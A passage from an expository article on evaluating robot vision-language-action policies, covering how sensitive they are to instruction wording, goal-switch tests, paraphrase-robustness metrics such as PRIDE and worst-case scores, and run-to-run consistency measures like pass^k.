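Most of the differences were smaller. For π0.5, Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they acknowledge that about 21 would pass by chance alone. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, would require z to exceed about 3.85. With 50 attempts per phrase and success near 50%, that means a gap of about 39 percentage points. The hot-plate result would easily pass, but the 20-point drop from adding "black" to "bowl" would not.

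Chance results are also unlikely to be spread evenly across tasks. On tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning data, 44% of pairs showed a significant difference of at least 18 points, far more than chance would produce. On other tasks only 5% did, about what the test would give if no single edit mattered. This is strong evidence that single-word edits matter on familiar tasks, but any one 20-point difference still needs a fresh test.

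Ambiguous nouns, such as "bottle" in a scene with two bottles, can also lower a robot's score. Watts and Cui removed a set by hand if the ambiguous phrase did worse, which eliminated eight of the 23 significant sets for π0.5. They kept sets in which the ambiguous phrase did better, since ambiguity could not explain that result. The rule is sensible, but they applied it after seeing the scores. Asking outsiders to mark ambiguous phrases before the robot runs would be safer, especially since the rule removed about a third of the significant sets.

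### The best wording, and rules for finding it

Some patterns held for both models. When "dish" replaced "plate", π0 dropped 19 points and π0.5 dropped 56. Specific everyday names generally worked better than category words. For example, "pepsi" beat "soda" by 39 points. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" added 44 points, although the two sound the same when spoken. Watts and Cui take this as a sign that the models react to tokens, the fragments that the software splits text into, rather than to whole words.

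Other patterns did not carry over even between tasks. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised π0's success rate by 61 percentage points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. The plainest wording is also not always the most reliable. On one LIBERO task, π0.5 succeeded in every attempt when told to "fire up the stove" but in only 6% of attempts when told to "turn on the stove".

Watts and Cui also searched for the wording that worked best. In each of three rounds, a language model wrote 16 rephrasings of a task, given the scores of all earlier ones. For π0, they retested the best phrase on 24 layouts, including six not used to choose it, and the gain persisted on those six.

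On twelve SIMPLER tasks, π0 scored 21 points lower on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones when given the standard instructions. With the best phrasing for each task, the gap was 3 points. Watts and Cui conclude that much of the apparent weakness on unfamiliar tasks comes from how the instructions are phrased.

This conclusion fits π0 better than π0.5. For π0, a task was "unfamiliar" if its standard instruction contained a noun missing from the training language, so a search over wordings could often address the cause by choosing another noun. For π0.5, unfamiliar tasks were those absent from its fine-tuning data. The best phrasing raised success on those tasks from 52% to 66%, and on familiar tasks from 97% to 99%. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks shrank only from 45 points to 33, and most of it presumably reflects skills the robot lacks.

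A user can't run dozens of simulations before each request, so Watts and Cui had a language model, Claude, write general rules based on 5,453 scored phrasings. It produced lists of 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" instead of "dish" and changing "onto" to "on". Before the robot moves, a language model uses these rules to rewrite the user's instruction once. The robot's own network stays the same.

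They tested the rules on the twelve SIMPLER tasks, none of which had supplied evidence for the rules. The test included 363 phrasings written by people who had watched a video of each task without seeing the standard instruction. The best type of rule list raised π0's success rate by a relative 16 to 27%, depending on the phrasings and the model that rewrote them. When Claude rewrote the human phrasings, success rose from 23% to about 28%, but rewriting under one generic rule, without the distilled list, achieved roughly half of that gain. For π0.5, the rules raised success on familiar tasks from 93.6% to 97.8% and made no difference on the others.

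Once a developer adds a rewriter, testing the robot's network alone no longer covers what users will experience. An update to the rewriter's language model can change the sentences that reach the network, and one rewriter in the study used a Gemini model name that always points to the latest version. Rewriting also takes several seconds, up to about 20 with Gemini.

The rules can also erase distinctions. Changing "dish" to "plate" is harmless unless there is a baking dish on the table, and after changing "burner" to "stove", the instruction no longer specifies which burner. A paraphrase test might not reveal either mistake, because all its sentences for a task have the same goal.

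### Why a robot that ignores language looks stable

Judged by its paraphrase drop, π0.5 was, oddly, much more stable on tasks it had never trained on in Watts and Cui's tests. On familiar LIBERO tasks, deliberately convoluted rewordings cut its success rate from 97% to 47%. On unfamiliar tasks, it scored 52% with the standard instructions, 50% with natural rewordings and 48% with convoluted ones. Watts and Cui suggest that the model attends to language only where it was trained to.

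Any test that uses only paraphrases can miss a robot that ignores its instructions. Such a robot's success rate doesn't drop when the instructions are rephrased, and that rate can be high if the scene makes the usual task obvious.

In an extreme example from *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced an instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", and the arm still fetched the salad dressing with nearly the same movement. When they removed the bottle, the arm reached for the bottle's usual place. They present these cases as illustrations and do not report how often the arm behaved this way.

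In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they tested ten models under seven kinds of change. Rewording the instruction lowered success by an average of 25.3 points, the second-smallest drop of the seven. To find out why, they gave the robots a blank instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT kept almost all its success on the LIBERO-Object suite. They then changed the target object in both the instruction and the goal check, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task.

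Fei and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely is too broad. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured success with and without an instruction on all four standard LIBERO suites.

| Model | Instruction | Spatial (%) | Object (%) | Goal (%) | Long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Given | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
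| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0 | Given | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| π0 | Removed | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
| π0.5 | Given | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| π0.5 | Removed | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |

OpenVLA-OFT does not need the instruction on LIBERO-Object, but without one on LIBERO-Goal, its success rate falls to about 10%. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) explain why it still succeeds at that rate. Given gibberish or an empty instruction, the policy carries out one default task, such as turning on the stove, and because the suite has ten tasks, the default is right about one time in ten. π0 lost most of its success on every suite, so reliance on instructions also varies between models.

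Removing the instruction is therefore an easy way to check the benchmark as well as the robot. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 tasks in another simulator, RoboCasa, compared with 47.8% for the same design trained with them. Even a perfect paraphrase score on those tasks would reveal very little about how a policy uses language.

### Asking for something else in the same scene

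A stronger check is to keep the scene the same and ask for a different task. Hou and Zhao (2026) did this in *LangGap* with 59 new tasks built from LIBERO scenes. They point out that if a scene supports k tasks, a robot that ignores language can have an average success rate of at most 1/k across them. Suppose it completes task i with probability qᵢ whatever the instruction. If it can complete only one task per episode, these probabilities add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 1/k. The limit doesn't hold if the robot can complete several tasks in one episode, for instance by working through everything on the table.

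The π0.5 model succeeded in 93.8% of attempts on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. When the instruction named a different object to pick up, the model succeeded 29.3% of the time. When the instruction named a different destination, the model failed in all 260 episodes.

A robot can also fail a new task because it understood the instruction but lacked the skill. Hou and Zhao checked that the simulated arm could physically do each task, but π0.5 had not practised the tasks in those scenes. Fang and colleagues addressed this more directly in their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, by recording whether the robot did the requested task or the one it had learned for that scene. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of attempts and the learned one in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%.

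Fang and colleagues also removed the object that belonged to the learned task and gave the same new instructions. Average success across three models rose from 20% to 40%. The robots could evidently do some of the tasks they had failed when the familiar object was in view. But they still failed 60% of the time without it, so missing skill probably explains a good part of the low scores.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, largely avoided the problem of skill by asking for objects that the robots had handled in other training scenes. On LIBERO-Object, four models completed the requested task in 0% to 11.5% of attempts and the original task in 69.5% to 95%. When the experiment was repeated with physical robots in six scenes, π0.5 succeeded with the requested object in 5.8% of attempts and with the original one in 74.2%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 3.3% and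 90.8%. Simulation therefore does not explain the failures, at least for these two models.

The same study shows that a robot can react strongly to changes in wording without following them. On LIBERO-Object, GR00T N1.7 almost never switched to a newly named object. Yet when Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, its success on the original task fell from 98.5% to 52.8%. A large drop in success under paraphrasing therefore doesn't prove that the robot uses what the words mean, because strange text may just disturb its movements.

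Whether a robot follows instructions can depend on the scene as much as on the model. Xie and Alanwar trained one OpenVLA-OFT policy on all four LIBERO suites and then swapped its instructions. It did the requested task in 98% of episodes on LIBERO-Goal and in 0% on LIBERO-Object. On LIBERO-Object, the π0.5 model completed the requested task in 28% of episodes, the original task in 30% and neither in 42%. Xie and Alanwar think the policies rely more on the instruction when it adds more to what the scene already reveals. Their one attempt to test this by changing the training images did not produce the predicted effect.

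### A paired test

To separate stability from deafness, a tester can combine both kinds of change. The robot starts from the same scene each time and receives an instruction for task A, a paraphrase of it, and an instruction for a different task B. It should do A, then A again, then B. This gives two scores:

- **Paraphrase success:** the probability that A is complete after a paraphrase of A.
- **Switch success:** the probability that B is complete, and A is not, after an instruction for B.

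Raghavan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use this definition of switch success, which they call Goal-Switch Accuracy, in *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?*. They tested eight methods for teaching a robot one task after another on LIBERO-Goal. With the best method, the robot met the new goal in 30.9% of attempts, but it met the new goal without also meeting the old one in only 21.7%. Checking only the new goal would have counted attempts in which the robot also did something nobody had asked for.

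Suppose A is turning on the stove and B is putting the wine bottle on the cabinet. The robot can do both when it gets the standard instructions, except perhaps in the last row.

| Told to "switch on the hob" | Told to put the bottle on the cabinet | Likely explanation | A measured case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns on the stove | Moves the bottle | It follows the meaning of these sentences | OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal, with the paraphrases of Xie and Alanwar |
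| Turns on the stove | Turns on the stove | The scene determines what it does | OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object |
| Fails | Moves the bottle | It recognises the training sentences but not the rewording | VLA-Adapter on LIBERO-Goal, with the paraphrases of Kim and colleagues |
| Fails | Fails | It lacks the skills, or unfamiliar text disrupts it | L2M, the weakest method tested by Raghavan and colleagues |

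A paraphrase test alone cannot distinguish the first two rows. This matters for OpenVLA-OFT, whose performance on LIBERO-Object barely dropped under Li and colleagues' paraphrases, even though it fetches the wrong item in that same suite when asked for a different one.

A changed-goal test alone cannot distinguish the first row from the third. VLA-Adapter switches between the LIBERO-Goal tasks almost perfectly with the standard instructions, but it fails on more than half of LIBERO-Para. The choice of paraphrases can also change which row a robot falls in. OpenVLA-OFT did the requested task in 97% of swapped episodes with Xie and Alanwar's paraphrases, compared with 65% on LIBERO-Para.

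The last row is the hardest to interpret because L2M completed only about 5% of tasks even with the original instructions, so its poor scores can't be attributed to language in particular. A tester should first confirm that the robot can do both A and B from the chosen scene. If no trained instruction for B exists there, removing the object used in A, as Fang and colleagues did, gives a rough idea of how much skill is missing. It also helps to record whether the robot did A, B, something else or nothing. Otherwise, the 42% of episodes in which π0.5 completed neither task would look as if it had simply ignored the instruction.

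How much B differs from A also matters, because a robot could tell "turn on the stove" from "put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet" by a single keyword. Raghavan and colleagues use stricter changes, in which only one part of the instruction differs, such as the object or the destination. They found 34 usable ones for LIBERO-Goal. Their software checks that the scene contains the necessary objects and that the simulator can score the new goal, but not that the arm can physically reach it.

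A correct final arrangement does not prove that the robot followed the instruction. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) reports that the robot sometimes achieved the requested spatial relation by moving the wrong object. For example, a robot told to put the bowl to the left of the plate can produce the same relation by pushing the plate to the right. The goal check therefore also needs to test which object moved.

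Yin and Zhang ran both halves of such a test on one system. Their modified π0.5 succeeded in 75.6% of attempts on LIBERO-Para, but in only 2.9% when its main language input named a different task. They also found that an instruction for the wrong task changed the standard π0.5's predicted movements about four times as much as a paraphrase did, compared with only 1.9 times for SmolVLA. Comparing predictions is a quick way to screen models, but a changed prediction doesn't show that the arm would complete the new task.

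Some testers score instructions in pairs. In simulated drone flights, *Fly as Instructed* (2026) counts a pair as a success only if the drone carries out both instructions from the same start. The best system succeeded with 80.6% of single instructions, 56.4% of pairs with different meanings and 38.2% of pairs with the same meaning. Two independent attempts at 80.6% would both succeed only 65% of the time, so the 38.2% is not directly comparable to an ordinary success rate. It is still well below 65%, which suggests that rewording caused trouble, unless the paired instructions were harder to begin with.

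Requests the robot cannot carry out need different scoring, because there is no B to complete. Raghavan and colleagues propose recording whether the arm moves at all and how often it completes the original task anyway. If asked to "put the kettle on the stove" in a kitchen with no kettle, a robot that turns on the stove has done worse than one that stays still.

People also change their minds after the robot has started, which a test with one instruction per episode doesn't cover. When *Heed* (2026) switched the instruction partway through, the policy completed the new task in only 4.4% of episodes (96). In 44 of those, it had finished the old task first.

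## Scores for stability across wordings

Suppose a buyer tests two kitchen robots, running policies A and B, on turning on a stove. Both succeed every time with the original instruction, so the buyer tries the same ten paraphrases on each. Policy A succeeds in 70% of attempts with every paraphrase, while policy B always succeeds with seven and always fails with the other three. The scores that robot studies report most often are identical for the two policies, though a user would soon notice the difference.

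In the formulas below, p(w) is the probability that the robot succeeds with wording w in a fixed starting scene. The original instruction is w₀ and the paraphrases are w₁ to wₙ.

| Score | Formula | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | p̄ = (1/n) Σ p(wᵢ) | 70% | 70% |
| Absolute drop | p(w₀) − p̄ | 30 points | 30 points |
| Ratio to original success | p̄ / p(w₀) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
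| Spread | max p(wᵢ) − min p(wᵢ) | 0 points | 100 points |
| Worst-phrasing success | min p(wᵢ) | 70% | 0% |

### Average, drop and ratio

Average success is the chance that the robot succeeds on a paraphrase picked at random from the list. The average can be high even if the robot always fails on one phrasing. It also mixes sensitivity to wording with general skill, since an arm that drops half of what it picks up will score badly however the instructions are worded.

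The absolute drop in success after rephrasing, or paraphrase drop, takes general skill into account. But a robot that rarely succeeds with the original instruction can have only a small drop, and one that never succeeds has a drop of zero. The ratio adjusts for this by giving the share of the original success rate that remains after rephrasing.

These scores can give different impressions of the same results. On LIBERO-Para, VLA-Adapter's success rate fell by 51.9 points, while that of π0.5 with a frozen language part fell by 39.5, a clear advantage for π0.5 on this score. The ratios of paraphrase success to original success are closer, at 0.47 for VLA-Adapter and 0.50 for π0.5, so both lost about half of their original success. On the paraphrases, VLA-Adapter succeeded more often, at 46.3% compared with 39.1% for π0.5. This success rate is the most useful score for a buyer who wants the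 robot that works more often.

The ratio becomes erratic when the original success rate is low, and it is undefined when that rate is zero, as it was for VLA-Adapter in Yin and Zhang's physical test. Readers can also confuse it with the drop in percentage points. In the tests by Watts and Cui, π0 succeeded in 36.1% of attempts with the standard instructions and 23.0% with people's own phrasings, a loss of 13 percentage points, or 36% of the original rate. Wang and colleagues avoid this confusion for visual changes by defining both the drop and the ratio. For paraphrases, they use the success rate and the drop.

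### Spread and the worst phrasing

The spread separates policy A from policy B at once, but it uses only the best and worst phrasings, so one odd sentence can determine it. Other measures use the whole list. The standard deviation across phrasings is 0 for policy A and 46 points for policy B. *PromptSensiScore*, a measure for text models that *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) describes, averages the difference between every pair of phrasings:

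S = Σ |p(wᵢ) − p(wⱼ)| / (n(n − 1)/2), summed over all pairs i < j

Ten phrasings form 45 pairs. For policy B, one phrasing works and the other fails in 21 of these pairs, so S is 21/45, or 47 points.

Another option is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It has no units, so researchers can compare tasks scored in different ways. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) applies it to embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The median across tasks was 2 to 6%, but for some models it reached 30 to 45% on individual tasks. For robots, the measure tends to make those with low success rates look unstable, because a standard deviation of five points gives a coefficient of about 6% at a 90% success rate and 50% at a 10% success rate.

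A robot that always fails has no spread in success rate across phrasings, so the spread means little without the average. Worst-phrasing success avoids this problem because it is high only if the robot does well with every phrasing tested. But adding a phrasing can lower the worst score and never raise it, so two worst scores are comparable only if they come from the same list of phrasings.

Chance distorts both measures. Suppose the tester gives policy A five attempts with each of the ten paraphrases, as many as Kim and colleagues gave each LIBERO-Para sentence. Over many repeats of this test, the worst paraphrase in each would average 38% and the best 97%, an apparent spread of 59 points even though the true spread is zero. Even with 50 attempts per paraphrase, the apparent spread would average about 20 points. Testers can guard against this by picking out the worst phrasing in one set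 of episodes and measuring it again in another, as Watts and Cui did for the best one.

With a single attempt per paraphrase, the tester cannot tell the two policies apart, because both produce about seven successes and three failures. The reason is that the variance of a single result has two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = Var[p(w)] + E[p(w)(1 − p(w))]

Here Var and E are the variance and the average across wordings. The first term is the variance due to differences between wordings, and the second is the variance due to chance within each wording. The total is 0.21 for both policies, but it comes entirely from chance for policy A and entirely from wording for policy B. Only repeated attempts with the same wording can reveal this difference.

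### Multi-prompt scoring for text models

Researchers working on text models argued for several of these scores in 2024. Benchmarks at the time usually gave every model one fixed instruction per task. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues tested 20 language models on 39 tasks, with well over 100 checked rewordings of the instruction for most tasks. On one task, T0pp ranked first under one wording and ninth under another.

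They argued that the score should depend on its purpose. A developer who will build one fixed instruction into a product should look at the best wording, and confirm it on fresh examples. Someone assessing a new model in general should use the average. For products in which users write their own requests, Mizrahi and colleagues proposed a combined score:

combined score = max × (1 − (max − average))

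For policy A this is 0.7 × 1 = 0.70, and for policy B it is 1 × 0.7 = 0.70. Policy B's perfect score on its best wording offsets its unevenness, so the combined score does not distinguish the two policies either.

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, argued for scoring models on their worst wording instead, since users can't be expected to know how best to phrase requests. They wrote ten paraphrases of each of a set of everyday requests, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own. Llama-2-70B-chat had an average estimated win rate of 54.9% with the best wording of each request and 9.4% with the worst. Taking the highest and lowest of eleven scores probably widened this gap somewhat. Larger Llama models did better on average but were no more stable across wordings. The worst wording also differed from model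 to model, with almost no overlap across all seven. If robots behave the same way, a list of phrases that one model handles badly will be of limited use in predicting which phrases another will handle badly.

Cao and colleagues found the worst wording separately for each request and then averaged the resulting scores. Averaging each wording over all examples first and then taking the worst average can miss most of the sensitivity to wording. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured four language models and attributed 54% of the variability on individual examples to the interaction between the wording and the example. A single wording was rarely the worst for every example. The effect of wording also varies by task in robots. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" helped π0 on one task and hurt it on another, so averaging the two tasks would conceal much of the effect. Testers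 should therefore calculate the spread and the worst score for each task before averaging.

A more recent proposal keeps the whole distribution. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, estimate, for each question, the share a of wordings that a model answers correctly. From these shares they calculate the chance that at least one of k differently worded attempts succeeds, and the chance that all of them do:

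Access@k = E[1 − (1 − a)ᵏ]

Reliable@k = E[aᵏ]

E is the average over questions. With k = 5, the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders in 53% of 118 pairs of models whose average scores differed by no more than two points.

To check whether wording mattered beyond chance, the study also compared attempts with different wordings to repeated attempts with the same wording. Attempts with different wordings disagreed more often in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On one benchmark, Qwen-3 8B's attempts disagreed 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed.

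Robot researchers use the average and the drop much more than the other scores. Kim and colleagues report no standard deviations, and Wang and colleagues report them across whole runs rather than across phrasings.

### Which policy suits which use

Most people have their own way of asking for something and will repeat it if the robot fails. To see how policies A and B would serve such users, a tester can use the formulas of Faghih and colleagues with p(w) in place of a, averaging over wordings instead of questions. If each user makes three attempts with one wording, the results are:

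| | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| Policy B | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Policy A is the better choice for a home where someone is watching and a failed attempt only wastes time, because repeating the command will nearly always work. With policy B, a user who repeats one of the three bad phrasings will never succeed. Prompting the user to try other wordings would solve this, since at least one of any four different phrasings from the list must work.

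Policy B is better where the operator can control the wording. A factory could put the seven good phrasings on buttons, or make a language-model planner choose from them, and the robot would then succeed every time. Policy A would still fail in 30% of attempts with any wording. Worst-phrasing success ranks A above B, so a factory that chose by this score would pick the worse policy for its use.

Neither policy is acceptable if people can say what they like and a failure could hurt someone. Policy B's failures are at least repeatable, so a tester can find them and the developer can block those phrasings. That helps only if the test list includes all the phrasings that fail, and nobody can list everything people might say.

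### How PRIDE is calculated

All the scores so far weight every sentence on the list equally. PRIDE (Paraphrase Robustness Index in Robotic Instructional DEviation), which Kim and colleagues propose, instead gives more credit for distant paraphrases. Its calculation has four steps.

The software first compares the keywords. It ignores function words such as "the" and uses Sentence-BERT, a language model, to turn each remaining word into a list of numbers, e, so that words with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each of the n keywords oᵢ in the original, it finds the most similar keyword pⱼ in the paraphrase and then averages these similarities:

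S_K = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(e(oᵢ), e(pⱼ))

The cosine is 1 for identical words and lower for less similar ones. Because the average covers only the original's keywords, extra words in the paraphrase do not lower the score.

Next, the software compares sentence structure. A parser converts each sentence into a tree that shows which words depend on which, labelled with parts of speech and grammatical relations instead of the words themselves. The tree edit distance, TED, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one tree into the other. Dividing by the combined size of the trees, |T_O| + |T_P|, gives

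S_T = 1 − TED / (|T_O| + |T_P|)

The third step combines the two similarities into a paraphrase distance:

PD = 1 − (αS_K + (1 − α)S_T)

The weight α is 0.5 by default. Finally, an episode scores PD if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails. These are the published distances for three paraphrases of "Turn on the stove":

| Paraphrase | Keyword distance (1 − S_K) | Structural distance (1 − S_T) | PD |
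|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully turn on the stove | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Turn on the range | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Is the range hot yet? | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Success with the last sentence counts about eleven times as much as success with the first. The structural distance of "Turn on the range" is oddly high, since the sentence has the same grammar as the original and similar noun swaps average only 0.05. Presumably the parser took "on the range" to describe a place.

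The paper's main text and appendix do not explain how these episode scores become the published percentages, which run from 32.0% to 69.2%. They can't be simple averages. The published distances average about 0.24 across the 4,092 sentences, so even a perfect robot would score only 24%. Kim and colleagues almost certainly divided the credit that each robot earned by the credit available:

PRIDE (%) = 100 × Σ PDᵢsᵢ / Σ PDᵢ

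Here sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. On this reading, PRIDE is a success rate in which distant paraphrases count for more.

Policy A would score 70% on any list of phrasings, because its success does not depend on distance. Policy B's score depends on which three phrasings fail. Suppose the ten distances are 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.50. If the three most distant phrasings fail, policy B scores 51%, and if the three closest fail, it scores 89%. PRIDE therefore does not measure how uneven a robot is. It would also score a robot that fails on the phrasings closest to the original instruction higher than one that fails on the most distant phrasings, which is hard to justify for most users.

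### The 22% overestimate

VLA-Adapter had a plain success rate of 46.3% on LIBERO-Para and a PRIDE score of 36.1%. Kim and colleagues call the relative difference "overestimation":

(46.3 − 36.1) / 46.3 = 22.0%

The gap is therefore 10.2 percentage points, not 22. It shows that VLA-Adapter's successes were concentrated on paraphrases close to the original. For the standard π0.5 the overestimation was only 8.4%, so its success depended less on how far the paraphrase was from the original. The term "overestimation" is somewhat misleading, since the plain success rate correctly counts what happened and is too high only if distant paraphrases deserve the extra weight.

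PRIDE also ranks the seven configurations in the same order as the plain success rate. It adds some information about where each robot succeeds, but on these results it would not change anyone's choice of configuration.

### Distance and difficulty

On their project page, Kim and colleagues describe PRIDE as "weighting success by difficulty", which assumes that sentences further from the original are harder for the robot. Their evidence for this is reasonably good when results are averaged by type of rephrasing. The correlation between a type's average distance and its average success rate was between −0.67 and −0.88 for the seven configurations, so distance accounts for roughly 45 to 77% of the variation between types. However, PRIDE weights individual sentences, and averaging by type removes the differences between them.

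When Watts and Cui changed "Pepsi" to "pepsi" in an instruction, success rose by 44 points. The word and the grammar are the same, so the paraphrase distance would be zero or close to it, depending on whether the software distinguishes capital letters. PRIDE would therefore give almost no credit for success with the lowercase version, even though the change had a large effect on the robot's behaviour.

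PRIDE also relies on the assumption that rewording makes a task harder, because distance can only increase as a sentence moves away from the original. But the lower-case "pepsi" made the task easier, and π0 succeeded with slightly more of the deliberately convoluted phrasings (24.5%) than of the ordinary human ones (23.0%). The score uses no information about the robot, its training or the scene, all of which affect how hard a sentence is.

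These counterexamples don't show how often distance is misleading, because they come from a different simulator and Watts and Cui were looking for edits with large effects. The π0.5 model also did much worse with convoluted phrasings on familiar tasks, as PRIDE would predict. Distance seems to be a fair guide to which types of rewording are hard on average, but not to how hard a particular sentence will be.

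The choice of α also affects the scores and the ranking of models. Every configuration's score fell as Kim and colleagues gave more weight to keywords, and X-VLA overtook the OpenVLA-OFT model trained on four suites once α reached 0.9. LIBERO-Para also includes a table of plain success rates for each type of rephrasing, which avoids both the weighting and the assumption behind it.

### Common phrasings and rare ones

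Neither equal weights nor PRIDE's weights reflect how often people use each phrasing. If f(w) is the share of real requests that use wording w, the success rate users will experience is

p_use = Σ f(w)p(w)

Policy A succeeds 70% of the time, however often each phrasing is used. Policy B does better than that if its three bad phrasings make up less than 30% of requests. If they make up 3%, policy B succeeds 97% of the time. But if one of them is "switch on the hob" and the household uses that phrasing for 60% of its requests, policy B succeeds at most 40% of the time.

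There is little good data on how often people use each wording. Faghih and colleagues weight all wordings equally and suggest weighting by observed frequency as an extension. Watts and Cui collected 392 human phrasings and found that counting repeated ones more than once changed the overall success rates by less than a point. This is weak evidence about real use, because 363 of the 392 phrasings were unique. The phrasings also came from the researchers' acquaintances, not from people who give a robot the same orders every day.

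Records from robots in use would be better but would have their own bias. People stop using words that don't work, so the phrasings a robot handles worst would gradually disappear from the records, even though a new user might still try them first.

A weighted average can hide a serious problem even when the shares are accurate. A phrasing that makes up 0.1% of requests can change the average by at most 0.1 points, but a robot that receives 100 requests a day will hear it about once every ten days. Every score described here also counts a failure that wastes a few seconds of the user's time, such as standing still, the same as one that could hurt someone, such as turning on the wrong burner.

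The average success rate, weighted by how often people use each phrasing, is the most informative single number for everyday convenience. Where some failures are dangerous, a tester should also list the phrasings that must work, including rare ones, and set a minimum success rate for each. This takes many more episodes than estimating an average, because the tester must try each phrasing enough times to tell whether its failures are due to the wording or to chance.

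## Scores for stability across repeated runs

When a user repeats an instruction word for word, policy A may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, while policy B gives the same result every time. Researchers measure run-to-run consistency by resetting the scene, giving the same instruction again and comparing the results, actions or both.

### Why the same instruction can give different actions

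A language model writes its output one token at a time. It calculates a score yᵢ for each possible next token i, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives the usual formula:

P(i) = e^(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If a planner is choosing between "open" and "turn", which have scores of 2 and 1, it writes "open" 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

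A planner may write different plans for the same instruction even at temperature zero, where in theory its output should be identical every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen model gave 80 different answers when sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

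The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch affects the order of its additions, so the amount of other traffic can change a score very slightly. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, that is enough to change the chosen token when the top two scores are close, and all later tokens may then differ too.

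Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fastest version of this fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

Even with the temperature set to zero, a robot would not repeat its movements exactly. Policies such as π0 generate movements from random noise, which the temperature setting does not control. In physical trials, the objects never return to exactly the same places, and a slightly different first movement changes the next camera image and so the next movement.

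When a model writes a whole control program in advance, much of the variation between runs comes from writing the program. In *Write Once, Plan Many* (2026), several models wrote planning programs for tasks such as mazes and box packing, with five independent attempts each. The standard deviation of the success rate reached 0.55 on some tasks. This is the largest value possible for five results between 0 and 1, and it means that two or three of the programs always worked and the rest never did. A user could avoid this variation by reusing a program that works, but it would return if the model had to write a new one.

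### The chance of succeeding every time

In 2024, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. The similarly named pass@k is the probability that it succeeds at least once. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass^k = pᵏ

If attempts are independent, a robot that clears the table correctly nine times out of ten (p = 0.9) has a 0.9⁸ = 43% chance of getting through eight evenings (k = 8) without a failure. For a 90% chance, it would need to succeed in 98.7% of attempts.

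A tester doesn't know p and has to estimate pass^k from n runs, of which c succeeded:

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. With nine successes in ten runs, estimated pass^2 is 36/45 = 0.80 and estimated pass^8 is 9/45 = 0.20. The robot may well have p = 0.9, in which case its true pass^8 is 0.9^8 = 0.43. An estimate from one set of ten runs can be far from that value, since ten successes would give 1 and eight would give 0.02, but over many such tests the estimates would average 0.43.

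The estimate is always zero when there are fewer than k successes. For this reason, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports (c/n)ᵏ instead, which varies less but is too high on average. With ten runs, p = 0.9 and k = 8, it would average about 0.55, while the true value is about 0.43. Both estimates are more accurate when n is much larger than k.

Researchers calculate pass^k for each task and then average, so the result depends on how evenly an agent's failures are spread across tasks. In *τ-bench*, an agent handles simulated customer-service conversations and changes a database. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. GPT-4o must have completed some tasks almost every time and others rarely, and a company could limit it to the tasks it completes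 reliably.

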